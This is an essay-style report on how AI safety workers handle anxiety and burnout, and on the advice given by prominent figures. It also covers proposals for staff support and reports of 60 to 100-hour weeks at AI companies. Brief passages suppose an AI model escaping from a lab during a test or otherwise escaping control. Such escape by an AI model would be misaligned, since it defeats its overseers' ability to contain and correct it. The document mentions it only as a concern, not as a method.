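Rob Bensinger loved Salamon's essay, but thought such advice tends to treat AI and daily life as separate "magisteria" (domains with their own rules). Parents who save for a child's college also have a reason to stop AI from killing the child first, so work on AI risk can serve ordinary family goals. Half the posts he read seemed to leave out everyday life, and the rest seemed to ignore how AI would change it. He wanted more writing that covered both dentist appointments and Dyson spheres (hypothetical structures built around a star to capture its energy).

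He also thought many people need to hear nearly the opposite of Salamon's advice, because they ask too little of themselves, are less fragile than they fear, and could do useful work before sorting out all their personal problems. He thought some might be happier for it. He was wary of posts that associate worrying less with words such as "healthy" and "grounded" without arguing for the connection, though he credited Salamon with making real arguments.

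Another reader doubted that work on AI risk does much for a person's own family, because one person's effort changes the outcome so little. To use an invented figure, if someone's whole career lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average. That is an excellent reason to do the work, but it lowers their own child's risk of dying by only one in a million. Bensinger replied that keeping AI from killing him and the people he loves is hardly self-sacrifice. This is true of the goal, but it doesn't address how little one person's work changes the risk. For most people, the case for missing a child's bedtime to work on AI has to rest on the benefit to people outside their family.

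Salamon agreed that there is only one world, and that children can grow up only if it stays habitable. But she replied that people often don't think or feel as though there were only one, so a plan that seems reasonable in theory can still harm the person who follows it. This persuaded Bensinger about children, and he wrote that having them could be wise for the sake of inner harmony, even if it did nothing about AI. His main point still holds, since a parent's plans still have to take AI into account, and Salamon didn't deny that.

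Her reply is weaker as practical guidance and offers little to help someone choose between a Saturday workshop and a Saturday with friends. Bensinger had wanted her to describe the best balance between work and the rest of life. She thought that weighing one against the other makes sense in short, well-understood crises. Otherwise, she would act from something closer to instinct and see which habits make people more capable over the long term. She admitted that she didn't have the right words for this.

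She mostly agreed with Bensinger about the people who could do more. She wrote that many of them underestimate themselves and too seldom try anything hard or scary, and she suspected that they are often the same people who burn themselves out. Neither offered evidence of how common this is, but a researcher might, for example, fill 60 hours a week with routine experiments to avoid proposing the one project that frightens them, and could benefit from both pieces of advice.

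## Calm and serious leadership

Someone deciding between a Saturday workshop and a Saturday with friends may look at how better-known people in the field behave. Resting can feel like a failure to grasp the danger if those people sound frantic, and the danger can seem less real if they sound relaxed. Several prominent figures have therefore given advice about mood and tone as well as hours. Most recommend calm, but they disagree about how much reassurance anyone can honestly offer. Readers have sometimes objected more to the person giving the advice than to the advice itself.

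### Karnofsky's advice to jog

Holden Karnofsky gave some of this advice before he joined Anthropic, in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, arguing that AI might make this the most important century in history. He ended the series in September 2021 with *Call to Vigilance*, which he wrote instead of the usual call to action because he thought people knew too little about which actions would help. He described his own mood as "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance". He thought someone who grasped the stakes of AI would need to sit down and might feel slightly sick, rather than cheer and get going as they might over a billion-dollar business idea.

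By vigilance he meant doing the few things that seemed clearly good and otherwise getting into a better position to act later. Readers could learn about AI and national security, meet other interested people, and move towards a relevant career when they saw an opening. This advice suited his forecast of a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. The advice is harder to follow under the much shorter timelines Lifland's team gave in November 2026.

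In his February 2023 career guide, *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky warned against a fanatical "time to be a hero" attitude. Sceptics had asked why anyone who believed the stakes were so high would work normal hours, or have hobbies or children. Some believers agreed and were trying to work around the clock without holidays. Karnofsky thought this was a very bad idea and told them to jog rather than sprint.

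Karnofsky argued that choosing the right job, being good at it and having sound judgment make the difference between achieving nothing and achieving an enormous amount. People who go "all in" risk their open-mindedness, mental health and decisions, so they may lose more than they gain from the extra hours. They also get little feedback, and someone will call their work useless or harmful whatever they do. Karnofsky thought the stakes were too high for anyone to feel in full, and that nobody should try. He suggested that researchers take a day every few months to ask how their work fits into the larger problem, which makes sense given his later estimate that the odds of doing good were close to even.

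The pace he recommends is vague. Early in the guide he tells people to work "intensely but sustainably", and near the end he tells them to work about as hard as they would in another job. A former corporate lawyer could take that to mean 60 hours a week. He says he draws on observation as well as theory, but he describes no cases. He also credits balanced people in ordinary jobs with many of the best events in history, without giving examples.

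A measured tone can also make listeners too comfortable. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a personal account from 2026, describes how its writer heard Karnofsky explain on a podcast why working at AI companies was sensible, and felt confident in their own seriousness. Around that time, the writer scoffed "smugly" at the idea that an AI might escape from a lab during a test. Karnofsky takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, but a listener can easily mistake a calm speaker for one who thinks the danger is small.

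### Elmore on urgency and seriousness

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which holds protests calling for a pause in the development of advanced AI. In an EA Forum essay from around the start of November 2024, she argued that freaking out about existential risk doesn't help. She noticed in herself an impulse to keep the danger in mind at all times, but considered it a delusion that refusing to live normally was a way of fighting it. She believes she can do a small part to reduce the danger, but rejects "heroic responsibility", the idea that there must be some way for her to fix it alone.

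Elmore wrote that when people try to leave this state of alarm, they are pulled back in by their allies, who mistake urgency for seriousness. In her experience, urgency makes people jump between quick plans that achieve little. Some PauseAI US volunteers, for example, are frustrated that protests take a lot of cooperation and start small. They would rather make a tweet or video that goes viral, which they could do alone in days or weeks. When she defended a strategy that would take perhaps three to six years longer but bring benefits along the way, they told her she wasn't taking the problem seriously enough.

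A volunteer could reply that a slow campaign may finish too late. Under the invented forecast used earlier, a six-year campaign that starts in 2027 has a 46% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, and a nine-year campaign has a 34% chance. A video would almost certainly be ready in time. If the campaign did no good until it finished, it would then have to do two to three times as much good as the video to be the better choice. Elmore expects so little from viral posts that she would probably expect the campaign to do far more than that.

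She worried most about people who repeat "three years" like a mantra. She suspected they were telling themselves that they only had to keep going that long, because by then they would have either succeeded or died. Some become so burnt out that they start to see an upside to dying, which she called awful. For someone who adopted the mantra when she wrote, the three years end in November 2027. If the danger is still there, they will have to carry on without having planned for it.

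One commenter asked whether this meant that nobody should work on scenarios with the shortest timelines. Elmore questioned whether people were really working on those scenarios or "just panicking" and talking themselves out of anything that took too long. Elmore added that if nothing useful could work within three years, people should give up on that period and do slower things, but did not claim that nothing could. An evaluator who can test this year's models can clearly do useful work in that time. Elmore's complaint is about panic, so it doesn't count against someone who calmly carries out a two-year plan.

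In *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, posted on 9 November, Elmore described how fear had affected her judgment. In 2023 she had put the chance of the worst outcomes, such as extinction or the collapse of society, at 20% to 40%, but a year later it felt more like 60%. She attributed some of the increase to advances in AI and to politics, but most of it to having felt scared and powerless every day. She thought the same must be happening to people who had been afraid for longer. This is one person's introspection, but if she is right, constant fear distorts the forecasts that people use to decide how hard to work.

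She also thought that exaggerated urgency drives the public away, because people dismiss the speaker as a street preacher. In her view, activists exaggerate partly because many are libertarians who think only near-certain doom could justify regulating AI. A commenter from outside the San Francisco Bay Area said this didn't match their experience. They had often heard people in the field say that even a 1% to 10% chance of catastrophe was enough reason to take the problem very seriously.

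Elmore is calm about pace but not gentle with opponents. She wrote on her blog in June 2026 that hesitating to correct people who build dangerous AI would "sell out the entire world for their comfort". In an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she accused respected figures in AI safety, including the host, of selling out.

Campaigners also have to consider how unstable people might react to them. In 2026, someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that the alleged attacker had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of how people worried about existential risk had sounded the alarm. A single case can't show how alarm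 affects other people, but it gives organisers a reason to be careful.

### Barak's reassurance and its critics

In December 2025, a gloomy LessWrong post called *Turning 20 in the probable pre apocalypse* reached a score of more than 400. An 18-year-old in China replied that the post had made them feel less alone. They had just held a winter solstice gathering for three people, and now felt they could keep doing meaningful things instead of being trapped in a routine.

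Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, saw the post and its comments and was worried about the young people in the community. On 1 January 2026 he responded with *You will be OK*. It mainly argues that if there is, say, a 30% chance of a doom someone can't prevent, they should mostly think about and plan for the other 70%. Americans and Russians went about their lives during the Cold War despite the threat of nuclear war. Governments and companies should still prepare for the bad outcome, even if it is unlikely. Where people have some control, as they do over traffic accidents, they should take sensible precautions and then stop thinking about it. Barak thought that even people whose job is to lower the chance of doom, as his partly is, do it better if they don't worry all the time.

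So many readers objected to the title that he added an explanation. He was predicting that AI would most likely improve life enormously for most people, and proposing a working hypothesis for daily life. He admitted he was deeply unsure of his predictions.

One young reader found the post baffling, and wrote that it is much easier for a Harvard professor with a well-paid job at a leading AI company to feel that things will be fine. The reader added that the professor probably has more savings than the reader could build up in another decade, and that he belongs to institutions that stand to gain power from AI. The reader compared him to someone on a hill reassuring villagers on the beach as a tsunami approaches.

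Barak agreed that he was materially comfortable and that young people face much more uncertainty about work than he does, but said his comfort was only a two-inch mound of sand against extinction. He wasn't sure why someone worried mainly about jobs would refuse to work at an AI company. The reader answered that they worried a lot about both jobs and extinction, but agreed with him about not acting out of panic or despair. Barak's wealth is a good reason not to treat his prospects as evidence about a 20-year-old's, though it doesn't make his advice wrong.

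An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, raised a different objection. Barak kept answering fears about jobs by saying that the future was hard to predict, but the employee saw that uncertainty as the problem. Young people usually plan by trusting experts, and experts on AI contradict one another. The employee would have welcomed comfort from an older friend, but not from someone earning millions from what might be humanity's biggest mistake. Barak thanked the employee and conceded that he had addressed only some of people's worries, perhaps not the most important ones. The employee had not expected to narrow their disagreement and was surprised by how much they cleared up.

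Other readers attacked the reasoning. A former hospice worker pointed out that people can't always change a risk but can still make choices that depend on it, such as putting family ahead of career for a while. Barak rejected the comparison with terminal illness because he considers doom much less likely than death is for a terminally ill patient. In another reader's parody, a ship's captain hears that there is an 80% chance of hitting an iceberg and tells the crew to focus on the other 20%. This is absurd because the captain can steer. Most people have almost no influence over AI, but AI safety workers have a little, so Barak's argument applies less well to them than to the public.

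One commenter objected to Barak's Cold War example, saying that simple precautions would have greatly improved people's chances of surviving a nuclear war, and that society neglected them partly because people assumed everyone would either be fine or die. Barak replied that perhaps the United States should have built the fallout shelters it planned, but that people would still have been wise not to live in fear.

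The original poster joined the discussion, saying the post wasn't meant to sound resigned, and thought people could take the risk to heart and still be productive and happy. Barak replied that they agreed. Another participant, who thought AI was more likely than not to kill everyone, said that feeling the risk deeply got in the way of reducing it. So people with very different forecasts were giving similar advice about daily life. Their disagreement was mostly with Barak's prediction and his decision to state it as fact in the title.

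Five months later Barak received the opposite complaint. In *AI is a Meteor. Don’t be a Dinosaur* (Barak, 2026), an article for Harvard's graduating students, he urged them to master AI and use it as much as they could, while holding companies and governments to account. One reader thought the title sounded like a threat from someone building the meteor. Another, who teaches computer science, found the article tone-deaf and said it projected "a certain kind of mania", since students already knew about AI and many good ones couldn't find jobs. Barak answered that he had written it after learning that many students used only basic chatbots, and that he was optimistic about their prospects. Readers mentioned what OpenAI pays both when they found him too soothing and when they found him too urgent, so changing tone may not help much when listeners suspect a speaker's motives.

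### Calm people who expect disaster

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks people can be very alarmed about AI without being in a grim mood. He argued this around 2015 in a series of essays about guilt, posted as So8res. He wrote that many people have an internal "grim-o-meter" that they try to match to the state of the world, like a film detective who gets grimmer as a kidnapped child's danger grows. Soares called this a terrible plan. The meter has perhaps seven to twelve settings, too few to track a world of billions of people, and someone who tried to match it to the world might have to leave it at the maximum until humanity was safe. He would set it by the task at hand, getting grimmer when the work becomes harder and relaxing when there is a chance to rest. He thinks people can look at the bad things in the world, feel cold resolve, and then enjoy a picnic.

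Yet in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he urged people to sound more alarmed in public. He argued that listeners pick up on a speaker's shame, and that if people talk about extinction as if it were embarrassing to believe in, others will treat it that way. At a dinner with an elected official, he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest remark any of them made was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a far bigger worry, and that this could start in as little as three years.

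These two pieces of advice are compatible. Soares explains in a footnote that by courage he means naming the real problem plainly, which a person can do politely. A researcher could tell a senator over lunch that AI may kill everyone, offer to explain why, and still sleep well that night.

As evidence, Soares cited the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five gave strong praise. With so few people, the approval rate among similar professionals could be anywhere from about a third to nine tenths. Soares acknowledged that few of the celebrities they emailed replied, most people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public. Nobody sent a milder version of the book to a similar group,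 so the praise can't show that bluntness works better.

An earlier fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies file annual safety reports, was just as hard to interpret. After the governor vetoed it, a friend of Soares who had helped draft it thought a weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill had failed to convey the danger, because requiring only annual reports doesn't sound like a response to possible extinction. He acknowledged that each of them could fit the veto to what they already believed.

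One commenter disagreed with Soares about many things but liked the advice, and suggested that people find a position they can state without embarrassment, even if it is not that everyone will die. Another warned that people who have never thought about the danger may feel insulted, or take the speaker for an ideologue, if the speaker treats it as obvious. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe.

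Yudkowsky is an even clearer case of calm alongside extreme alarm. *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, from December 2025, gives his three answers to journalists who ask how he is coping with the end of the world. He thinks the character who goes mad as doom approaches is a boring cliché. He refuses to make the end of the world a story about his own feelings. And he decides to stay sane, by keeping stupid or dramatic reactions out of his mental plan for what he will do. He insists that this is a choice about how to act, not a prediction that he won't go insane. He doubted that more than a few people could copy him, and published the methods only because Raymond Arnold, who wrote the essays on slack, asked him to. Arnold had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about existential risk, and found it helpful to hear that he could choose not to be.

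Kaj Sotala thought this covered what to avoid but left out the harder question of what people should do if their sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world and the world is going to end. Another reader, who wanted to campaign for AI safety, found the pessimism demotivating and doubted they would bother if they believed there was a 99.5% chance of death. Yudkowsky's composure could not fix that, because the forecast itself was discouraging.

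### Whether a leader's composure changes anything

Nobody appears to have tested whether a leader's calm affects how long AI safety workers stay in the field, how well they judge risks, or how many hours they work. Advice about tone is based on personal experience and the plausible idea that moods spread. *Here have a calmness video* suggests that people panic about AI at least partly because they see others panicking. Frightened people also post more than calm ones, so a forum can look more frightened than its readers are. The writer's own calm video, in Finnish with English subtitles, came with no data on whether moods spread this way or whether the video helped.

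Research on other workplaces gives the idea some support. According to the summary in *Neurophysiological markers of asymmetric emotional contagion*, a leader's positive emotions can lift a group's mood and performance, while negative ones can disrupt its coordination. *The Impact of Emotional Leadership on Subordinates' Job Performance* (Wan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 362 questionnaires and found that subordinates performed better when their leaders scored higher on emotional leadership. But this is a correlation, and leaders may find it easier to be emotionally skilful with a team that is already doing well.

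Cheerfulness can also backfire. *When Does the Leader's Positive Expression Get a Positive Response From Members?* cites several studies in which a leader's positive display reduced people's effort in some situations. Followers' moods also affect leaders. *Tweet you right back*, a study of social media during the covid pandemic, found that followers' anxiety predicted leaders' anxiety. A well-known researcher who spends the day reading frightened replies may therefore find it hard to stay calm for others.

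These studies mostly measure cheerfulness or anxiety, whereas Soares and Elmore recommend describing a terrible danger in a steady voice. An experiment on that advice would have to keep the facts the same while changing the tone. PauseAI US, for example, could randomly send new volunteers either a calm or an urgent welcome message, with identical forecasts and requests, and count how many still came to protests after six months and after two years. The urgent message might retain more volunteers at six months but fewer at two years, which is roughly what Elmore's argument implies.

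If 20% of volunteers who got the urgent message were still active after two years, compared with 25% of those who got the calm message, the experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A single campaign group might have to combine several years of newcomers or run the experiment with other organisations.

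## What organisations are asked to do, and what they do

How bearable a job is depends partly on a leader's tone, but also on the deadlines managers set, whom they praise, and whether they approve time off. In August 2026 Julian Hazell, whose forum post prompted Kelly Bene's comparison with academia, suggested several changes that employers, funders and the wider community could make. He was anxious about AI himself and wrote that he didn't know how much anyone could do. He mainly wanted to point out the problem, and hoped others would have better ideas.

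### Hazell's proposals

Hazell wanted someone to maintain a vetted network of therapists experienced with clients who work in AI safety. Two directories already existed, the EA Mental Health Navigator and a list on the blog Astral Codex Ten, but he hadn't found them very helpful when looking for a therapist. A commenter who worked in mental health liked the idea, but thought burnout and shortages among clinicians made it almost impossible for now. The commenter preferred training laypeople, which is easier on a large scale.

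Hazell suspected that much of the remedy lay in everyday norms, because Greenberg's respondents had mostly described chronic strain and not clinical disorders. He wanted the community to stop rewarding "hardcoreness" so strongly. No one controls a community's norms, but a single team could adopt a proposal from a commenter who hoped to enter the field. Before starting, a new employee would write down what they care about, what might burn them out, and how they plan to prevent it, for example with hobbies or fixed time off. They would then show the plan to their manager, so that nobody would later wonder why they were pulling back. This might suit someone with a permanent post, but a fellow on a three-month contract may not want to discuss burnout with the person who decides on the extension.

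Hazell's other proposals were:

- group programmes designed for people in AI safety
- generous mental health benefits from employers
- lightly organised circles in which AI safety workers meet regularly to support each other
- training for managers, perhaps from a therapist who knows the field well

He thought many AI safety organisations already offered good benefits, but he wasn't sure. He also advised grant applicants to ask for extra money to support themselves or their staff. Benefits and better managers can't help a researcher between fellowships, so the people with the least secure work would have to rely on the therapists, groups and circles.

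Two readers suggested activities that people could join without thinking of them as mental health support. One wanted someone to pay for places in San Francisco Bay Area sports leagues and send sign-up links to the AI safety organisations there. The other had worked on safety problems in another industry, where people responsible for similar problems at different companies met regularly to discuss them. The meetings were for solving technical problems, but they also made this reader feel less alone in dealing with those problems. A busy evaluator who would never join a support circle might go to a meeting like that because it helps with the job.

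### What the lost output would be worth

Hazell asked Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, to estimate how much work the field loses to poor mental health. Its rough estimate was 6–7% of total output, with an 80% interval of about 3% to 13%. Hazell only skimmed the model's report, but he found the conclusion fairly reasonable and guessed that the true loss was larger.

The interval expresses the model's uncertainty, not sampling error, because nobody measured workers' output for this estimate. Greenberg's survey offers a crude check, since 52% of respondents thought their difficulties did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness. If each of them lost five hours of a 40-hour week and everyone else lost none, the average loss would be 6.5%. It would be 2.6% if they lost two hours and 13% if they lost ten. The model's range is therefore plausible, but only because "moderate harm" is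 vague enough to cover a loss of anywhere from two to ten hours a week.

McAleese estimated that the field has 1,100 full-time workers. At that size, a loss of 6–7% is equivalent to 66–77 people doing nothing all year, with an interval of 33 to 143 people. Hazell guessed, using what he called "fake math", that the field should be willing to pay at least millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions, for something that cut the loss by one percentage point. One point is equivalent to 11 full-time workers, so its value depends on how much a year of one person's work is worth to the field.

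| Value of one person's work for a year | Value of one percentage point for a year | Break-even spending per worker |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.1 million | $1,000 |
| $200,000 | $2.2 million | $2,000 |
| $500,000 | $5.5 million | $5,000 |
| $1 million | $11 million | $10,000 |
| $2 million | $22 million | $20,000 |

"Millions" is therefore easy to justify, but "tens of millions" requires that each person's work be very valuable or that the improvement last for many years. If a worker's output is worth $200,000 a year, an employer could spend $2,000 per worker, enough for ten therapy sessions at $200 each, and break even if average output rose by 1%.

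Gaining that percentage point may be harder than it sounds. If the total loss is 6.5%, an intervention would have to remove about 15% of it across the whole field, including among people who never sign up for anything. Some of the loss is also probably common to any workforce, since people in other professions get depressed too. But Hazell's comparison with recruitment is a good one. The field spends a lot on recruiting new people, and 11 extra workers' worth of output is just as useful when it comes from people who already know the job.

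A commenter on one writer's proposals agreed with most of them but questioned whether anxiety is simply a loss. People in AI safety change careers and work hard because they believe that the stakes are high and too few people are working on the problem. The same belief makes them anxious, so it may be difficult to reduce the anxiety without reducing the motivation.

Suppose the belief makes someone 20% more productive, and the stress it causes then reduces their output by 7%. They are still about 12% more productive than without the belief. A therapist who relieved the stress without changing the belief would raise that gain to 20%, while one who convinced them that their work was nothing special would eliminate it. The objection therefore counts against comforting people by playing down the danger, but has little force against training managers or paying for therapy, which don't require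 anyone to change their mind about AI.

### The Generator Residency

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* says the field is good at bringing people in but pays too little attention to what happens to them afterwards. Its writer spent the summer of 2026 in the Generator Residency at Constellation, the shared office where burnout seemed to have causes besides long hours. Programmes can count applications, fellowships completed and jobs found, but it is much harder to report that someone stayed effective for five years because the role suited them and their manager was decent. A newcomer who leaves after six unhappy months still counts as a success in the usual statistics.

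The writer enjoyed much of living and working among AI safety people and thought it made an unusual career less lonely. But a colleague was bothered to find he had picked up other people's gestures and speech patterns so noticeably that someone could tell whom he had been copying. Another resident reminded everyone how insane their conversations would sound to outsiders. Employers decide how many evening dinners and talks to hold and whether missing them harms anyone's career, though they can't choose their staff's housemates.

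The writer noticed that some people with poor follow-through could be "remarkably sharp and effective when something is on fire", and could imagine a field with such high stakes praising people who respond well to emergencies while looking down on clear expectations and useful feedback. Such praise can also create emergencies. A manager who ignores a grant report for a month and then finishes it at three in the morning may look more dedicated than one who sent it in on time.

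The writer gave the example of a junior employee who spends a week confused about what their manager wants. A week is about 8% of a 12-week fellowship, which is more than Fable 5's central estimate of what the field loses to poor mental health. Clearer instructions might be the cheapest improvement available to many organisations, and they would also help people who aren't distressed.

Weak management may drive away experienced recruits first. Someone with ten years in a good newsroom, law firm or security team knows what competent collaboration looks like, and may have a spouse, children and a professional reputation to consider before moving to San Francisco. The field needs such people partly because organisations have little time to supervise beginners. Kelly Bene cited late-2025 interviews in which hiring managers and funders told MATS that organisations were hiring only senior people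 who could work almost independently.

The writer planned about twenty interviews for the autumn on how AI safety work affects relationships with people outside the field. They would be run through SPAR, a programme that pairs mentors with newcomers. The main product would be a practical guide to explaining a career change, moving to the Bay Area or keeping up an old friendship. The writer also valued these relationships as a check on reasoning, since outsiders don't share the field's assumptions. If the first ten interviews suggested that relationships were mostly fine, the writer would worry less.

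Twenty interviews can't show how common a problem is, and the writer accepted that other intense fields might produce the same patterns. The project could learn more about this by including a few junior doctors or start-up employees and their families. Kelly Bene wanted surveys of how people find their first jobs in the field, especially those changing careers in mid-life, who have less patience for a string of short contracts. He pointed out that one change to how programmes fund and employ people would help everyone who passes through them, while the cost of individual support grows with every new worker. He also thought good practices are easiest to adopt while a field is young.

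The writer thought that people who encourage others to leave careers and move cities have some responsibility for what happens to those who agree, but did not want the field to spend large amounts of money on wellness.

### A case for psychological support as safety work

In a 2026 LessWrong post, one writer called psychological help for AI safety workers a neglected and useful kind of AI safety work, and expected it to matter more as the pressure grew. The writer had run no studies and relied on anecdotes, including several occasions when colleagues got more done after someone addressed their problems.

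The writer wanted to change three moods in the field: stress, defeatism, and a feeling of business as usual. People who are stressed or defeatist push themselves too hard, and people who feel it is business as usual don't push hard enough. The writer considered all three psychological problems with psychological remedies. This goes further than Hazell's proposals, because a counsellor who accepted it might sometimes try to make a client more worried. Most clients would not expect that from therapy, and an employer who paid for the therapy would have an obvious interest in the result.

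The writer was most concerned about what frightened people might do. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, some people had begun to say "we are in the endgame". The writer expected this feeling to spread after worse incidents, and feared that somebody without support would do something desperate that outweighed everyone else's good work. The worry is not just hypothetical, because someone has attacked Sam Altman's home, though nobody has shown that better support would have prevented the attack.

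Yet the writer also believed that desperate measures were needed and often led to better outcomes, and worried that psychological reasons might keep people from taking useful extraordinary steps. A therapist can help someone sleep, talk to friends and wait a week before acting, but has no special ability to judge whether a bold campaign against an AI company is wise. The writer admitted having no good solution.

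A more ordinary reason to provide support was that the field has few senior people. When one of them burns out, the field loses years of practical knowledge that newcomers can't quickly replace. The writer thought the necessary work required little money and no rare skills, so the main obstacle was inertia. That seems optimistic, given the shortage of clinicians and Hazell's difficulty finding the right therapist.

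One reader had longer and less certain timelines than the writer and doubted that the same support would suit everyone. The reader argued that psychological work that helps in one strategic situation can harm in another. For example, a counsellor might help a client accept having only two years left. If AI took another thirty years, that client could reach middle age without savings or a family. The reader hoped to find methods that keep people healthy and clear-headed under a wide range of forecasts. Help with sleep, panic or a bad manager would probably qualify, because it is useful whatever the timeline. Another reader thought many AI safety researchers had undiagnosed ADHD and had succeeded so young that they never built strong routines. This reader recommended testing, medication and better work habits.

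Another reply concerned who should provide the mental health support, which the post had listed next to career coaching. The list reminded the reader of a criticism in Asterisk magazine. According to the reader, the magazine had pointed out that people in the community around LessWrong often rely on the same group for research and mental health support, which is likely to produce a cult. The reader accepted that using outsiders would give the field less control over its researchers, but thought their health mattered more.

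This is a serious problem for Hazell's peer circles. The field is so small that someone who tells their circle they can't cope may soon find one of its members on a hiring panel. Circles would be safer if their members worked on different problems at different organisations, and if no member hired or funded another.

Outside therapists have a different drawback. The post mentioned workers who can't tell a therapist what is troubling them because of confidentiality agreements or because the information could be dangerous. Colleagues may then be the only people allowed to hear the details, but the reader didn't want colleagues as a therapy group. An employer could get around this by approving a few independent therapists in advance and binding them to secrecy. Staff could also discuss much of their distress without revealing technical details, since a therapist can help someone who is losing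 sleep over a model's escape without knowing how it escaped.

### Who uses the support that exists

Rethink Wellbeing runs free groups, funded by the EA Infrastructure Fund, in which peers guide one another through methods from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Replying to Hazell, its operations lead wrote that earlier groups suggested the programme could raise productivity by four to eight hours a week. Rethink Wellbeing planned to prioritise AI safety workers in a new round in November 2026, and was considering partnerships with employers who would offer the programme to their staff.

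Four to eight hours is 10–20% of a 40-hour week, well above the 6–7% that Fable 5 estimated for the average worker. Both figures could be right if the people who join a programme are those who struggle most. For example, if a third of the field lost eight hours a week and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be about 6.7%. But to give those people back eight hours, the programme would have to solve their problem completely, and few treatments do that.

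The operations lead didn't say how Rethink Wellbeing had measured the hours or whether it had compared participants with anyone else. A comparison matters because people tend to sign up when they feel worst, and many would have improved without help. The earlier participants came from effective altruism and similar groups in general, so AI safety workers might respond differently. Rethink Wellbeing could test its claim by randomly assigning participants to start in November or February and comparing the two groups' working hours in January.

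If the lower figure is correct, about 110 AI safety workers would have to take part and gain four hours a week each to raise the whole field's output by one percentage point. At eight hours each, 55 would be enough. That is a realistic number, but Rethink Wellbeing was struggling to reach people. It advertised mainly on forums, the messaging service Slack and through organisations where it knew someone, so it tended to miss people outside these channels.

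A professional coach described the same problem. After ten years in effective altruism and nearly five as a coach, they had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from the movement outside conferences, and fewer than half led to clients. A Slack channel for coaches and therapists in the movement had 122 members, and the Mental Health Navigator listed 80 providers. The coach concluded that the field had both the need and the capacity, and couldn't explain why so few people got in touch.

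This coach admitted running a low-pressure business, so other coaches may be much busier. People may also get help from their own doctors, or through an employer's health insurance, without anyone in the movement hearing about it. The coach's experience doesn't contradict the clinician who warned of staff shortages, because a movement can have plenty of coaches and still lack psychiatrists. A simpler explanation for some of the silence is that exhausted people struggle to compare 80 profiles and write to strangers. They might be more likely to accept an appointment that a manager or fellowship had already arranged and paid for.

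Fellowships have begun to do a little of this. According to the LessWrong post, many places now employ community health managers. These managers aren't counsellors, and most lack the time to look for problems before somebody reports one. MATS presents its extensions as a way to continue research, but they may also reduce strain, because a fellow who knows in March that funding will last until December has one less reason to work weekends.

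An April Fool's Day post on LessWrong about ways AI safety might fade out just when it was most needed made a similar point about support. Its writer called investment in community health the vaguest and most important of the proposed remedies, and wanted people to help each other "not only on paper or by offering funding".

Nobody has published how many AI safety organisations provide therapy, how many employees use it, or whether those employees stay longer. Employers could collect the first two figures without learning who had asked for help. One of Hazell's readers asked what distinguishes the people who reported the fewest difficulties in Greenberg's survey. They might have better managers, closer friends or steadier contracts, and each explanation would suggest a different way to spend money on staff support.

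### Hours at AI companies

At the companies that build advanced AI, efforts to support staff conflict with pressure to work much longer hours. In February 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, according to Fortune (2025). He also recommended coming to the office at least every weekday. Fortune linked such schedules partly to competition with China, especially after DeepSeek's success.

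Many people reportedly work far more than Brin recommended. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) described core researchers and executives as working relentlessly. One of them, Josh Batson of Anthropic, no longer had time for social media and got a similar thrill from reading about colleagues' experiments on the company's Slack. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* summarised the same reporting and gave a range of 80 to 100 hours a week.

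The BBC heard similar accounts in August 2026 from current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic described pushes of more than 90 hours a week that could last for weeks, according to TechSpot. A former technical employee of OpenAI had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, and was now working 50 to 60 at another start-up, except before releases. Ninety hours a week is almost 13 hours every day, which leaves someone who sleeps eight hours a night about three hours a day for meals, travel, family and everything else.

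According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*, an engineering director at Google predicted in 2022 that AI would make a four-day week possible by 2025. OpenAI encouraged other employers to consider four-day weeks while some of its own staff were working the equivalent of two full-time jobs.

These reports come from people whom journalists found or who wanted to talk, and nobody has published typical hours for a whole company. They are mostly about people who build models, so a safety researcher at the same company may work fewer hours.

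### Lambert's account from inside a model team

Nathan Lambert responded to the reports of 100-hour weeks in *Burning out*, published on Interconnects on 25 October 2025. He was helping to build Olmo, a family of openly available AI models, and many of his friends were overworked too. Lambert, who had rowed for Cornell University, compared building a leading model to elite sport. Both involve distant goals, small tasks that add up and long waits before a team can see how it compares with its rivals.

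Lambert thought AI researchers should learn from athletes to value rest, because mental sharpness can fade faster than physical performance. As he burned out, his writing got worse and he became less able to spot technical dead ends. Schmied and Salamon feared this kind of loss, although Lambert was building models, not working on their safety. A researcher who misses a dead end can work 80-hour weeks for months on something a rested colleague would have abandoned in the first week.

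He attributed the long hours to changes in the work. Around the launch of ChatGPT, a team might refine a model in two or three stages, with one or two people managing a process. By late 2025, whole teams had to coordinate many streams of data and experiments that fed into a few models a year. Each improvement took more effort, and researchers had to keep track of so many details that they lost their hobbies and peace of mind. Hiring could relieve some of this, but each new person would also need to learn those details.

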